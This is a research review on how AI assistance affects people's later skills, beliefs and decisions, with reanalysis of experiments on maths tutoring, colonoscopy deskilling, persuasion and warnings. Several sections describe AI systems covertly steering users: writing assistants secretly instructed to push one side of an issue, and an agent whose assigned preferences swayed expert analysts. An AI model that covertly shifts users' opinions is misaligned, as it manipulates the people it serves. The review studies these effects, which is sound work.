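In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned high-school mathematics classes to practise with an ordinary GPT chatbot, with a version designed to work as a tutor, or without AI. All the classes then took an exam without AI.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points and the tutor by 36. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 points lower than those who had practised without AI. The difference for pupils who had used the tutor was only 0.4 points.

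Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced these figures but found that the 5.4-point loss is less certain than the original analysis suggested. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and may all do badly if one lesson goes wrong, so 25 scores from one class contain less information than 25 from different classes. The experiment had 2,848 results but only 44 classes. Bastani and colleagues allowed for this, but the usual correction can understate the uncertainty when there are few classes and they are unevenly distributed. For example, six of the 13 classes with the ordinary chatbot had teachers with no class in either other group, so those teachers' classes offered no comparison between kinds of practice.

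Correcting for the small number of classes raised the p-value for the loss from 0.02 to 0.11. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The estimated loss shrank to 2 points when the researchers left out the adjustment for differences between teachers. The data still suggest a loss, but they are also compatible with no loss.

The comparison between the two chatbots has the same problem. Pupils who had used the tutor scored 5 points higher on the exam than those who had used the ordinary chatbot, but the interval runs from 2 points lower to 12 points higher. This is the closest thing to a randomised comparison of hints and answers, and it doesn't settle which leads to better exam scores. The experiment does clearly show that practice scores are a poor measure of learning. Pupils with the tutor scored 36 points higher in practice than pupils without a chatbot,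 but they had no detectable advantage on an exam taken minutes later, and a gain of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Doctors look for adenomas during a colonoscopy because these growths can turn into cancer. A common measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate in examinations done without AI, before and after four Polish centres introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience. After the AI was introduced, they used it on some days and not on others.

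The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after (a difference of 6 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, had no apparent fall, but doctors found too few of them for this to be very reassuring.

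The study has no group of doctors who never got the AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

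The examinations with AI are also hard to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors achieved before they had AI, though this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI was partly making up for a decline in the doctors' performance, and that earlier trials may have overstated its benefits by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. That's possible, but a change in the patients or workload that lowered detection for everyone could produce the same figures.

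The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose change was not statistically significant. Rates fell furthest at centres where they had started high, as we would expect if some of those rates had been high partly by luck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation and treats the study as an early signal.

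### Practising with AI can help

Other studies have found that people do better alone after working with an AI. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, Lira and colleagues (2025) report that people's unaided writing improved after AI-supported practice. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who received help written by ChatGPT on mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. ChatGPT supplied only teaching material in this study, and participants could not ask a chatbot questions.

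There is some evidence of this in colonoscopy too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested assistance adjusted to what a learner driver still needs to practise. Sixty people learned to park or race in a simulator, and those with this kind of assistance improved their unaided driving by up to seven times as much as those with ordinary assistance. But this doesn't show how they compared with people who had practised entirely alone, and even an improvement seven times as large could be small if the other group hardly improved.

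### Three reasons why people might do worse

The simplest explanation for the losses is lack of practice. Someone who copies an answer doesn't work through the problem, so they reach the test less prepared. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to an earlier one, which must have helped people who had already solved it themselves. In Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, Liu describes the concern as the loss of "desirable difficulties", meaning the struggle that builds skill.

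*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers some support. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. After accounting for effort and initial ability, the researchers found no association between improvement and how often participants asked the AI for help. However, the study did not assign participants to different levels of effort, so more motivated people may have both tried harder and learned faster.

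Lost practice is a poor explanation for the Polish results. Those doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they did nearly as many without AI in the second period as in the first. Lost practice doesn't explain the reading experiment very well either, because an adult who has been reading for decades shouldn't lose much skill by missing practice on five short passages.

A change in how much effort people expect a task to take could explain these cases better. Liu and colleagues propose that when an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels harder. That could make them want to use the AI more, which would reinforce the effect. People who rarely work alone may also not find out what they can do, and give up on problems they could have solved. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that the doctors became less motivated,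 focused and responsible when they worked without the AI, but their study didn't measure any of these.

The contrast when help disappears might also put people off. Someone who has just received 12 instant answers may skip the next problem out of irritation that the chatbot is gone, even if her general expectations about effort haven't changed. The instructions warned that the chatbot wouldn't be available for some problems, but people didn't know when it would go. Taking away the control group's sidebar in the second experiment only partly controls for this frustration, because losing worked examples you have already seen is much less frustrating than losing a machine that does the work for you.

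A second test the next day could help separate these explanations. Irritation at losing the chatbot should mostly have passed by then. Lost practice should still cause mistakes on difficult problems, but not on ones people could already do before the experiment. If people gave up early even on those, a changed expectation of effort would be the more likely cause.

### Has anyone observed a recovery?

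None of these studies found a loss and then followed people long enough to see whether it shrank. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. Their three test problems can't show a quick recovery either, because the last problem in the fraction experiments was also the easiest. The pupils in Bastani's experiment took their exam minutes after practising. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when the study ended. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025) as evidence of lasting losses after undergraduates used AI for coursework. That trial suggests that some effects outlive a single session, but not how quickly they fade.

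*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used one, and after it was withdrawn. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

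| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was withdrawn differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterward (95% confidence interval: 24% lower to 12% higher). In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. A lasting drop of that size would be hard to reconcile with the Norwegian figures, although the two studies counted different growths.

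Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the suggestion comes partly from the Polish study's own team. But the Norwegian doctors may have had no decline to recover from. The experienced ones found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and its sound signal annoyed some doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. Unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian one didn't test doctors without the AI during the months when they were using it.

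The less experienced doctors found more with the AI, but they were also still learning. On average, their examinations in the last phase came 17 months after those in the first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a decline. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The researchers report a single rate for the whole period after the AI, so a brief decline at the start would not show. They could check for one by comparing each doctor's first 20 or 30 examinations after the AI was withdrawn with the later ones.

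## How long do beliefs and language shaped by an AI last?

Researchers know more about how opinions shaped by an AI fade than about how skills recover, because a short survey is enough to measure an opinion again. In the longest follow-up, typically ten months after a single conversation with an AI, about a seventh of the conversation's effect on political attitudes remained. Most studies followed people for a much shorter time, and those on writing assistants and language borrowed from an AI took measurements only within the same session.

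### Writing with a slanted assistant

An AI can shift people's opinions just by offering to finish their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one of these groups and against it in the other. People could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them.

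In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Few people had simply let the AI write for them. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its text, and about a quarter of them never accepted any.

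People's posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. If it had gradually convinced them, the posts should have drifted that way as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, which psychologists call self-perception.

The researchers waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought before it, because people asked beforehand might have felt bound by their answers. Random assignment should have made those earlier opinions similar across groups, but the recalled opinions differed by 0.14 standard deviations in the direction of the assistant's slant. Some people seem to have remembered their old view as closer to the AI's than it was. That could slow any rebound, since people are less likely to return to an earlier opinion if they think they have always held their current one.

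*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a paper led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics such as the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the AI's suggestions moved people more than pre-written arguments did.

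Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Rejected suggestions can influence people's estimates in a similar way. These people were not a random sample, but the selection probably made a shift harder to find. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none had probably started further from its position than average.

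Self-perception can't easily explain a shift in people who wrote every word themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another possible explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant determined which ideas they saw, and its framing influenced what felt natural to write next. Someone who rejects a sentence about cyberbullying may still spend the next minute thinking about the harms of social media. The study wasn't designed to establish causes, so this remains a hypothesis.

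Both sets of experiments measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task, so they show that the shift lasts for minutes after the suggestions stop, but not whether it lasts until the next day.

### Borrowed words in later conversation

People also pick up an AI's vocabulary. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, 2026) ran two randomised experiments to test whether this vocabulary carries over into conversations between people.

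In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed it to be warm and empathetic for some people and to stick formally to company guidelines for others. Each person then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used and who asked about the task, never about the AI.

Anyone who has just answered complaints will use words like "response" and "please", so some overlap with the AI's text is expected even if the AI had no influence. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared what people said with the words their own AI had shown them and with the words the other version had shown someone else. An average utterance shared 3.00 words with the person's own AI and 2.79 with the other one. The difference of 0.21 was statistically significant, but amounts to only about one extra word in every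 five utterances. A second analysis put the increase at 16%, which the researchers translate as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance. The one-word figure looks too high, because 16% of 2.79 is less than half a word.

It is also unclear how much of this was style. The empathetic AI often wrote "sorry", while the formal one rarely did. A participant who had sent five apologetic replies would naturally mention apologising when asked how she approached complaints, just as she would if a human manager had told her to apologise. The result held when the researchers removed remarks that referred to the AI, but she could describe her apologies without mentioning the AI.

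In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams worked on a logic puzzle by video for 40 minutes, while a recorded AI voice gave messages at fixed intervals. The researchers checked whether teams switched to the AI's words, such as from "diamonds" to "gems", and compared this with the teams' words for things the AI hadn't just mentioned. Use of the AI's terms for central parts of the puzzle rose by 6 percentage points after it spoke. The rise was 15 points when the messages were helpful and the voice sounded human, and about zero when they were unhelpful and the voice sounded robotic.

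This shows uptake between messages, while the AI was still taking part. The interview better tests what remains afterwards, but it began soon after people stopped using the AI. A team's vocabulary might last longer than an individual's, because once several people say "gems" they can remind one another of the word without the AI. Checking that would require recording the same team on another day.

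### Cadets who changed their minds twice

If an AI's influence wears off, people should drift back towards their earlier views. The results of a field study of military ethics advisers probably have another explanation, although they look like this kind of drift.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to the reverse. Sacrificing the civilians meant the fewest deaths, about 4 million compared with 6 million. The cadets answered once without advice, again after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

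After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 ended on their original answer. Some explained that they were going back to it.

Most cadets who had changed their answers had moved towards sacrificing civilians. The second recommendation pushed them back towards their original views, so following the new advice and recovering from the old advice would look the same. The final answers suggest that cadets were following the new advice. If the early influence had simply worn off, cadets should have ended up on either side of their starting point about equally often. Instead, 19 ended with an answer that protected civilians more than their first one, which was the direction the latest advice had pushed, and only one ended with an answer that protected them less.

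The study therefore provides good evidence that opposing advice can quickly undo a moral shift, but little evidence of rebound, where people return to their earlier answer once the influence ends. Testing for rebound would have required a group that answered a third time without any new advice, preferably after a delay. Timing is also a problem for the 14 cadets who changed their answer at first and didn't change it back. Tossell and colleagues describe their change as lasting, but measured it only a few questions later.

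Cadets who had followed a human's advice did not clearly move back toward their original answers more than those who had followed a robot's. All ten who had followed the human changed their answer again, as did 18 of the 20 who had followed the robot, and the size of the movement back did not differ significantly between the groups.

### A week and a month

In the main follow-up in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats in the US chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Across this and a smaller follow-up (1,467 people in all), those who had discussed Republicans felt slightly warmer towards them a week later than the others did, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.23). Among the more extreme half of participants, the difference was 0.26.

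Effects were less lasting in another study of political division, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026). It tested AI conversation partners from the participant's own party or the other one, which either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Most of the effects had disappeared by the later measurement. One that remained was a change in issue distance, a component of the study's measure of disagreement, among people whose partner came from the other party but agreed with them.

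Opinions on specific policies seem to last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI that tried to change their minds about a political statement. A month later, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in one version of the experiment and 42% in another.

### Two months after losing faith in a myth

The clearest record of how a belief changes over time comes from an experiment on myths about psychology, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brain. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) asked 375 people to rate 16 such statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The experiment then focused on the myth each person believed most. A third discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replied three times with evidence fitted to their reasons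 for believing it. Another third read a textbook-style passage about it. The rest chatted with the same AI about something unrelated, such as firefighters.

These were the average ratings of the targeted myth among people who answered every survey:

| | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the myth with the AI | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Read a textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
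| Chatted about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

In the first row, belief fell by 39 points and was still 34 points down after two months, so 88% of the drop had lasted. From that row alone, the effect might seem to have barely faded.

The residual influence is the gap between the first row and the last. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimated it using all 375 participants and adjusting for their first ratings. The gap shrank from 36.6 points straight after the conversation to 29.6 after ten days and 20.8 after two months, or 57% of its initial size. Of the 15.8 points that disappeared, 6.0 came from people in the AI group moving back towards believing the myth. The other 9.8 points (62%) came from people who had never discussed the myth but came to believe it less.

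Regression to the mean may partly explain why an unrelated chat about firefighters weakened a belief about the brain. Corbett and Tangen picked each person's highest rating out of 16, and some of those ratings were probably high by luck, because the person was in a generous mood or moved the slider too far. A second rating of the same statement would tend to be lower. Straight after the chat, people could still remember their first rating and repeat it, but ten days later they would have had to judge the statement afresh.

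If that is right, the AI group's ratings would also have fallen over two months without the dialogue. The immediate gap of 36.6 points would then overstate how much the dialogue changed people's beliefs, and some of the later "fading" would correct that overstatement. Only the 6-point rebound clearly reflects people returning to the myth.

The 62% is approximate, partly because more people dropped out of the unrelated-chat group. By two months it had lost 20% of its members, compared with 12% of the AI group and 8% of the textbook group. The people who left may still have believed the myth. If their ratings were 20 or 30 points higher than the analysis assumes, the unrelated-chat group's share of the change would fall from 62% to 49% or 39%, though it would stay above half if the assumed ratings were capped at 100.

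The AI's advantage over the textbook shrank only slightly over two months, from 9.8 points to 8.2 by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' figures, because both groups moved back by similar amounts. Corbett and Tangen also report that the two groups had converged by then, because the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. That doesn't show that the advantage disappeared, though the data are too noisy to show that it held steady.

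The dialogue did not make people more sceptical in general, as their belief in the 15 other statements did not change significantly more than in the other groups. Corbett and Tangen contrast this with an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which more than two thousand people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. They also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories. Conspiracy theories tend to support one another, whereas someone can stop believing the 10% myth without rethinking anything else about psychology.

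### Ten months after an argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. People in the UK discussed a policy by text with an AI, another member of the public, a champion debater or a professional canvasser. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026, five to ten months after these conversations, 2,782 participants rated their agreement with the policies again.

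| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. An effect of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is small, but it came from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes and took place most of a year earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it is hard to explain why the effect lasted if people had only been saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

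In a separate experiment on behaviour, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

Together, these results and the one-month figures from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggest that most of the loss comes early. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, 40% would remain after one month but only about 0.01% after ten, far less than the 14% that did remain. The two studies used different AI models and issues, so their figures don't form a single decay curve, but a shift that survives the first few weeks may fade slowly after that.

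### Why some effects last longer

The longest intervals differ so much between kinds of influence that a simple ranking of what lasts would be misleading.

| What the AI influenced | Longest interval measured | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions after writing with a slanted assistant | Minutes | A shift of about 0.2 standard deviations |
| Words used in conversation | Minutes | About 0.2 extra words per utterance |
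| Answers to a moral dilemma | The same survey | 14 of 30 changed cadets ended away from their first answer, after opposing advice |
| Warmth towards the other party | One week | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | A reduction of about 20% |
| Belief in a psychology myth | Two months | 57% of the first effect |
| Donations | 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |
| Political attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 14% of the first effect |

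Changes in beliefs about facts seem to have lasted better than changes in political attitudes, which suggests that factual content makes an influence last. Facts certainly matter for the initial effect. In a 2025 experiment that Corbett and Tangen describe, Costello and colleagues told an AI to argue against conspiracy theories without using evidence, and the AI no longer changed people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded people, whether or not the claims were accurate.

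However, a larger initial effect isn't necessarily more durable. The AI made many more checkable claims than the human persuaders, and 14% of its effect remained at follow-up, compared with 5% of theirs. But the human figure is so uncertain that the true share could be as high as a quarter. A slowed-down version of the AI made about a third as many claims, and it would allow a cleaner comparison if the researchers reported its follow-up results separately.

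The textbook passage gave people accurate information without a conversation. At first, it left them 27 points less convinced of their myth than the unrelated-chat group, and after two months the difference was about 13 points. It therefore kept 47% of its effect, not far below the dialogue's 57%. Much of the lasting effect may have come from the content rather than from an AI responding to each person.

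Information seems to have less effect on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), how much people learned from an AI was correlated with changes in their attitudes, but not with whether they signed a petition. The AI that raised donations also relied on facts about what a gift to the charity achieves, and its effect was no longer detectable at the next opportunity to give.

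The effect of an argument that adds no new facts seems less durable, at least for the cadets. The adviser gave them a principle to apply to numbers they already had. About half of them changed their answer, but the change lasted only until the adviser offered the opposite principle. However, the cadets heard the counterargument within minutes, while people who had given up the 10% myth could easily go two months without meeting anyone who defended it. A fair comparison would give an opposing argument to both groups or to neither.

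Commitment is another possible explanation, since people who publish an opinion may feel they have to stand by it, and participants with the slanted assistant wrote what looked like a public post. If this were the main reason their attitudes moved, those who used none of the AI's text should have moved much less. The writing experiments ended too early to test whether commitment makes a shift last. Giving away real money is arguably a stronger commitment than ticking a box in a survey, yet it didn't detectably carry over to the next donation.

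There is little sign that people with strong prior views return to them sooner than others. People in the myth experiment had rated their belief at about 91 out of 100, and they regained few of the points they lost. The small increase in warmth towards Republicans that remained after a week was largest among the most extreme Democrats. Both results could partly reflect how much room people had to move, since someone who already likes Republicans can't warm to them much.

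How long an AI's influence lasts may depend more on what people hear after the conversation than on how strongly they felt before it. Partisans hear the case for their side nearly every day, and each repetition can undo a little of the AI's effect. Few people hear the myth that we use only 10% of our brains that often. This would explain why AI's effects on political attitudes faded more than its effects on belief in myths, although none of the studies measured what people read or heard between the conversation and the follow-up.

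An AI's influence can persist even if it fades quickly, as long as people keep consulting the AI. These follow-ups trace the effect of single conversations, but someone who consults the same system every week gets its view again before the effect of the last conversation has worn off. Suppose one conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains a month later. With a similar conversation every month, the shift would be 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it would level off just below 17. The real figure could be lower, because hearing the same case again probably adds less each time.

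## Do people notice the influence, and do warnings remove it?

People often notice that an AI makes mistakes, but they seem much worse at noticing how it has affected their own judgement. Warnings reduced bias inheritance in one series of experiments but had no detectable effect on opinions in another. Even where the warnings helped, people who had worked with the AI still made more mistakes than people who had worked without it.

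### Most people saw the AI's mistakes

In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments with tissue images, the AI mislabelled every image of one kind. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who used the AI said they had detected its errors, as did 80.7% in the third, where everyone used the AI at some point. Both groups still kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was gone.

Perhaps only the people who hadn't noticed were affected. That could be true of the second experiment, where people who had used the AI got 18% of these images wrong afterwards, compared with 5% for those who never used it. If the 58% who noticed had gone back to a 5% error rate, the other 42% would have needed an error rate of

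(0.18 − 0.58 × 0.05) / 0.42 ≈ 36%

That is high but quite possible, since a minority of people seem to have made most of the mistakes.

It is much harder to explain the third experiment this way. The group that started with the AI got 33% of these images wrong after it was switched off. Suppose that 80.7% of this group had noticed the errors, as in the experiment overall, and that everyone else got every one of these images wrong. The people who noticed would still have had an average error rate of

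(0.33 − 0.193) / 0.807 ≈ 17%

compared with 7% for people who hadn't yet used the AI. The share who noticed may have been lower in this group, because people who first sort images alone are probably better placed to spot a wrong label. If it was below about 72%, the people who noticed could in theory have been unaffected. But this would still require everyone else to get nearly every image wrong, which is hard to believe.

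Some people probably noticed the AI's errors and repeated them anyway. This can happen because people can say that an AI made mistakes without knowing which ones. Someone might remember two odd labels and put them down to chance, without realising that the AI was always wrong about slightly lighter images. Some people may also have said yes because the question suggested that there were errors to find.

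Even people who have worked out the AI's rule may not know how far their own standard has moved, because they can't see how they would have judged the same images without the AI.

People who look carefully at the images are more likely both to spot the errors and to avoid them, so comparing people who noticed the errors with people who didn't would not show whether noticing helps. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling a randomly chosen group about the errors.

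### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute (2026) took this approach in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. As before, participants sorted 60 tissue images with help from an AI that made one systematic error, then sorted 25 more without help.

In the first experiment, all 175 students used the AI. The researchers told 64 of them that it was wrong 20% of the time, told 52 that it was correct 80% of the time, and told the other 59 nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but emphasising the errors did more than emphasising the accuracy to reduce both how often people followed wrong suggestions and how much of the AI's bias they acquired.

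One possible reason is that "20% wrong" prompts people to look for errors. It implies that about 12 of the 60 labels will be wrong, so a student who hasn't found any after 30 images has reason to look harder. "80% correct" sounds more reassuring. However, earlier research on this kind of framing is inconsistent. According to Vicente and Matute, one study found that the framing affected how people used an automated aid for spotting letters. In another, which used a problem about surviving in the desert, people were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations if they were given a figure for its performance than if they weren't, but the wording of the figure made no difference.

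The second experiment tested a more general warning that AI can make errors and be biased. The 100 people who received it acquired less of the AI's bias than the 98 who didn't.

Neither experiment included people who worked without an AI, so they could show that a warning reduces the influence but not whether it removes it. The third experiment had three groups:

| Group | People | Warned about AI errors? | First 60 images | Last 25 images |
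|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned, with AI | 81 | Yes | With the AI | Alone |
| Not warned, with AI | 84 | No | With the AI | Alone |
| Warned, without AI | 78 | Yes | Alone | Alone |

The first two groups differ only in the warning, so comparing them shows how much it helps. The first and third groups received the same warning, so comparing them shows how much the AI still affects people who were warned. Suppose the error rates on the last images were 20% without the warning, 12% with it and 5% for people who never had the AI. The warning would have removed 8 of the 15 percentage points that the AI added, leaving 7.

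Those figures are invented, but the real results had the same order. The warning gave some protection, but people with the AI's support still made more errors than people who sorted the images alone. Whether the AI wrongly found the disease or wrongly missed it made no significant difference in the second or third experiment. This is a little surprising, because missing a disease usually seems worse than raising a false alarm, but no one's health was at stake in the experiments.

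In all three experiments, people received the information before they used the AI. It may have worked by making them look at the tissue instead of the label, so that they learned less from the AI. Vicente and Matute mention that similar warnings about biased search results have led people to search more thoroughly, which fits this explanation. A hospital that discovers a bias after its doctors have used a system for a year would instead need to undo what they have already learned. To test whether a warning can do that, researchers could give it when the AI is switched off.

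Warnings can also make people ignore correct AI advice, though the harm would hardly show in this task. People can sort the images almost perfectly by eye, so they lose very little by ignoring a correct label. A radiologist who starts to ignore the AI's correct marks may miss tumours. Vicente and Matute note that people who see an AI fail early on can become too reluctant to use it.

### Warnings about a slanted assistant

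Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman led experiments in which people wrote about a social issue with a biased writing assistant. Some participants were told about the bias before writing and others afterwards. Neither warning measurably reduced the shift in their attitudes. Most participants also didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced.

*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) claims that, in general, warning users about biased AI doesn't make them any better at avoiding its effects. That is too broad, given the tissue experiments. But Requarth gives a recognisable example of a confident user, a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried that it will influence her thinking because, she says, her "mind is active".

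Thinking actively helps more in some tasks than in others. People who sort tissue images have a rule, and a warning gives them a reason to apply it, but someone writing about the death penalty has no comparable way to check her opinion. If she learns that the assistant favored one side, she could try to move her opinion back, but she wouldn't know how far. She may also think the suggestions contained good points, and then she has no obvious reason to move it at all.

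### Facts that people know are false

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem with news reports. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. The researchers then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many people still mentioned the paint or the gas, including people who could recall the correction.

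This is called the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people keep relying on the paint and gas because learning that the closet was empty gives them no other explanation for such a fierce fire. In line with this, people relied on the paint and gas less when the correction came with another cause, such as evidence of arson.

In 2010, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang tested whether warnings stop retracted information from influencing people. A warning that explained this effect in detail, given before people started reading, reduced the influence but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts helped less. Combining the detailed warning with another explanation of the event worked best, but some influence remained.

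Johnson and Seifert's experiments only partly resemble the tissue experiments. Their readers learned that one particular statement was false, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants learned only that some of the AI's labels would be wrong. Those participants also had no gap to fill, because they had learned the correct rule before they used the AI. A radiologist who rejects an AI's mark is in some ways closer to the readers. She may conclude that a spot isn't a tumour, but unless she can identify it as something else, such as an old scar, the AI's reading remains the only explanation she has.

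Simon Clark and Lewandowsky have since tested the effect with AI-made content. Participants watched a deepfake, an AI-generated video of a real-looking person, who appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. After a warning that the video was fake, many participants still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. However, watching a video is different from receiving advice, and seeing a person confess may be more memorable than seeing a label above an image.

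### Experts and a coin flip

Image sorters and film viewers may not care very much about their answers. Professional analysts should care more, and have more practice at defending their choices. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the company behind the Claude models describes an experiment on whether experts really make the important decisions when an AI agent does much of the work. The full paper is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

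Fifty specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out cause and effect, analysed a farm advisory programme with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to recommend whether a fictional cooperative should extend the programme to all its farms or end it. The analysis required four choices about method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know that its preference had been assigned.

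The options below are from Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the percentages are from a Russian-language news report on the study, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

| Choice | The two options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or all equally | 90% |
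| How to compare farms | By their levels of productivity, or by how those levels changed | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. At least 72 in 100 of these choices would therefore have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

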